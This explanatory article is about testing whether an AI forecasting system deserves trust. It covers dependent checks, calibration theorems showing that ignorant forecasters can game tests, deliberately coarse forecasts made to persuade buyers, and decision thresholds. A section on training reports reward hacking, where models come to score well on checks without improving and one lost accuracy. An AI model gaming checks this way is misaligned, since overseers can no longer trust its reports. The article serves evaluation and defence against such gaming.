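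Suppose half of all bad forecasts come from strong models like this one and half from weak ones. The pass rates below then average to those in the first table.

| Check | Bad forecasts from strong models that pass | Bad forecasts from weak models that pass | Ratio after the checks above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | 75% | 5% | 2.00 |
| Consistency | 90% | 30% | 1.04 |
| Audit | 75% | 25% | 1.01 |
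| Agreement | 70% | 10% | 1.15 |

The backtest removes nearly all the weak models, so 94% of the bad forecasts that pass it come from strong ones. Bad forecasts from strong models pass the consistency check as often as good forecasts do, so that check adds almost nothing. Out of 1,000 bad forecasts, 177 pass all four checks, whereas only 48 would pass if the checks were independent. Out of 1,000 good forecasts, 432 pass. The true total is therefore 432/177, or 2.4, instead of 9. The manager's trust is 71%, and her probability of a stoppage is 16.5%.

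Doctors have the same problem when they combine tests for a disease. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are dependent, the accuracy of the second changes with the result of the first. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* measures this dependence as how often both tests are right, minus how often both would be right if they were independent. In the manager's example, 34.5% of bad forecasts fail both the backtest and the consistency check. If the checks were independent, 24% would fail both (60% × 40%), so the dependence is 10.5 percentage points. A tester with enough resolved forecasts could calculate the dependence for real checks.

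After the backtest, the manager would learn more from a check that strong models usually fail when their forecasts are bad. For example, she could test an older version of the system on two-year questions about factories. If 60% of good forecasts and 20% of the bad ones left after the backtest came from systems that pass, the ratio would be 3. A pass would raise the odds that the forecast is good to 7.3 to 1, and her trust to 88%.

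### When the forecaster wants to pass

The ratios so far apply only if nobody designed the forecast to pass the checks. A company that sells forecasts has a reason to design them that way, and theorists have worked out how well a forecaster who knows nothing could do.

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that such a forecaster can pass a calibration test by using a random device. For example, suppose she forecasts rain in multiples of 10%. It rained on 43 of the 100 days when she said 40%, which is 3 too many, and on 47 of the 100 days when she said 50%, which is 3 too few. Today she tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

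| Weather | If she said 40% | If she said 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Excess grows by 0.6 | Shortfall shrinks by 0.5 |
| Dry | Excess shrinks by 0.4 | Shortfall grows by 0.5 |

On average, the total error grows by only 0.05 whatever the weather does, and by less if she uses finer percentages. She can always find a suitable forecast or pair of neighbouring forecasts, because it can't rain too rarely on days she calls 0% or too often on days she calls 100%. Over many days, her errors become a tiny share of her forecasts. She needs the coin toss because, if her choices were predictable, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she said less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

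Better tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni 2003) considers every test that decides after a fixed number of outcomes and very probably passes anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. For each such test, a forecaster who knows nothing can randomize their forecasts in a way that makes them just as likely to pass, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. The tester therefore can't tell the two forecasters apart, even after seeing all the outcomes.

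Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, explain the proof as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, even a random one, she could state the true probabilities and pass. The minimax theorem then implies that she has a single random strategy that works about as well whatever Nature does.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example of a test that resembles a backtest. A forecaster passes if her forecasts gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than a baseline did. With ten yes-or-no questions and a baseline of 50% for each, the baseline gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one sequence at random and gives it a probability of zero, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. She fails only if the sequence she picked occurs, so she passes 99.9%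 of the time.

Requiring forecasters to beat the baseline by a clear margin defeats this trick. If the baseline's probabilities are correct, nobody has more than a 5% chance of assigning the actual outcomes at least 20 times the probability the baseline gave them. But the stricter test also fails honest forecasters when the baseline is nearly as good as possible, so Sandroni's theorem no longer applies. The economist Colin Stewart shows that a tester with her own initial beliefs can distinguish experts from charlatans if she accepts a small chance of failing a true expert.

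A forecaster who knows something can also pass a calibration test while withholding information to influence a decision. Suppose a company that sells stockpiles knows which half of factories have a 10% risk and which half have a 30% risk. If it forecasts 20% for every factory, it is perfectly calibrated, but customers who rely on the safer factories buy stockpiles they don't need. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses such deliberately coarse forecasts. The manager can guard against them by asking about several factories and checking whether the answers differ.

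### Ways round the theorem

**Rival forecasters.** A forecaster who knows nothing can't prepare for a rival whose forecasts she can't predict. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proved that a simple test can identify, after a fixed number of outcomes, which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. Each outcome moves trust towards whoever gave it the higher probability, as with the two recession forecasts at the start. But the test requires one of them to be informed. Foster and Vohra cite a proof that several ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test. They add that a forecaster who knows her rival's method and the scoring rule is again facing a test she knows in advance.

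A tester can make ignorant forecasters easier to catch by allowing fewer theories. If she knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, but not what it is, she can make each forecaster name one number. A forecaster who guesses 30% will fail if it rains on 500 of the next 1,000 days, and can't hedge by naming several numbers. Pomatto proves that this approach works when some mixture of the allowed theories is far enough from every allowed theory. If the tester also allows the mixtures, an ignorant forecaster can hedge again. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that such a forecaster can then pass any test that uses limited data and reliably passes true experts. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2010), Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues limit the theories differently and make the expert name a date by which she will have learned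 enough to give a precise forecast. Testers rarely know enough about wars or factory stoppages to rule out theories safely.

**Limited computing power.** Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a test for outcomes that can spell out a number followed by its factors, such as 8,051 followed by 83 and 97. The test fails anyone who, after seeing the number, gave its correct factors a very low probability. Someone who knows the true probabilities will rarely fail, but an ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing only if she can factor any number. However, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, show that if a reasonably fast program generates the outcomes, another reasonably fast program can pass every fast test that reliably passes true experts, even without information about how the outcomes are generated. Real events don't spell out factors,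 so the test has little practical use, but Foster and Vohra sensibly conclude that we should be sceptical when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

**Payment.** *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) replaces the test with a contract that the expert can accept or refuse. A buyer could offer one to a company that sells forecasts. For example, the seller receives $45, names the outcome she thinks least likely, and pays $100 if it happens. If she thinks the two possible outcomes are equally likely and can't learn more, she expects to lose $5 and should refuse. In the paper's example, an expert who can run a small study lowers her chance of paying from 50% to 37.5%, so she expects to gain $7.50 minus the cost of the study. A charlatan who is wrongly confident will still accept, and the paper proves that no contract attracts every expert and deters every charlatan.

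### Training a system on a check

A developer can unintentionally make a check useless by training a model to score well on it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual pattern. Early in training, outputs with higher scores are usually better, but further training produces outputs that score well without being better. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small example in which researchers rewarded a model for surface features of good legal reasoning. On 84 test questions, its score on those features rose while its accuracy fell, mainly because it stopped committing to answers and the reward didn't penalize that.

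Adjusting forecasts only to make them consistent can also make them less accurate. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, a model adjusted forecasts to fit the consistency rules without seeing the evidence behind the forecasts. This removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Consistency is better evidence when it is a by-product of learning to forecast. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast and then tested it on the ten consistency rules. Violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" rule, but rose on the negation rule.

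The manager should therefore ask which checks the developer used in training or in choosing between versions. If the developer tuned a strong model on all four checks, its bad forecasts may pass each one as often as its good forecasts do. In that case the total ratio is 1, so her trust stays at 50% and her probability of a stoppage stays at 14%.

She can also use checks that the developer didn't train on. ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent only on the rules it had used for repairs, so other rules could still expose its faults. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing rules at random, or having a second AI look for questions on which the forecaster will contradict itself. A forecaster that always says 50% satisfies seven of the ten rules, so it would pass three randomly chosen rules 29% of the time and five 8% of the time. The second AI could immediately choose one of the three rules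 that the forecaster breaks.

Keeping the checks secret helps only to a limited extent. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among tests she knows, and Sandroni's theorem covers that random choice too. Secrecy still helps if developers can't guess the possible tests or lack the resources to prepare for all of them. The tester should also replace her questions regularly and publish few details, because developers can learn from every score they see.

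### How much trust the decision needs

The stockpile is worth buying if the chance of a stoppage times the expected saving is more than the cost. With a saving of $8.46 million, the break-even probability is 1.5/8.46 = 17.7%. Any probability above that justifies the purchase, so the manager doesn't need to know whether it is 20% or 60%.

She needs 81% trust in the forecast to reach 17.7%. Multiplying the ratios gave her 90%, but allowing for overlap lowered that to 71%, which changes her decision from buying to not buying. Buying by mistake at a probability of 16.5% would lose only about $100,000 on average. If a stoppage could bankrupt the company, she should buy at a lower probability, because the average loss understates the harm.

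A precaution she can partly reverse requires much less trust. Suppose the parts keep well and the company can use them later, so the precaution costs only $0.75 million in storage and interest. The break-even probability then falls to 8.9%, barely above the historical frequency, and 7% trust is enough.

Waiting can also be worth more than either buying now or rejecting the stockpile. Suppose an inspection report is due in three months. There is a 25% chance that it will be bad and raise the probability of a stoppage to 40%, and otherwise the probability will fall to about 9%. The manager would buy only after a bad report. If the risk is spread evenly over the two years, waiting loses an eighth of the stockpile's benefit, and the average gain from this plan is

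0.25 × (0.40 × 8.46 × 7/8 − 1.5) = $0.37 million.

By comparison, the extra test of the system's older version is worth only about $34,000, because the system has a 48% chance of passing and buying the stockpile after a pass gains about $70,000 on average. The manager should therefore put more effort into getting the inspection report early than into further checks on the forecaster. Waiting is a worse idea when the danger grows quickly, as it did in March 2020.

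### Choosing among the checks

The costs in this table are rough and assume that the recipient already has access to the systems and data.

| Check | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | Cost | Commonest way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The tested answers fit together | At least one probability is wrong by a minimum amount | Minutes, and up to a few hundred dollars | A system hedges towards 50% or has trained on the rules |
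| Backtest | The system was accurate on questions like those in the test | The system is inaccurate, or the test was too small to detect its skill | Hours and hundreds of dollars, or more with a clean archive | Leakage makes the system look accurate |
| Comparison of new and old questions | The record probably applies | Trust should move back towards what it was without the record | An hour of thought | The questions look alike but depend on different things |
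| Early indicators | The system did better than the baseline on related events | The baseline did better | Months of waiting | Several indicators reflect a single event |
| Audit | The number follows from the stated inputs | There is an error, which may or may not matter | Hours to months of expert work | Every version shares a false assumption |
| Tests of a causal estimate | One kind of bias did not appear | The estimate is biased, or the control was a poor choice | Hours to days | The groups differ in something nobody recorded |
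| Comparison with past trials | The method has usually come close to trial results | Its estimates need much wider margins of error | Hours of reading | The past questions were easier, or researchers knew the answers |
| Agreement | A mistake peculiar to one system is less likely | At least one system is wrong, or one has found something new | The price of the extra forecasts | The systems share evidence and errors, so several count as little more than one |
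| Scoring against other forecasters | The forecaster predicts her peers well | She did poor work or has unusual evidence | A panel of skilled forecasters | Copies of one model agree on the same mistake |
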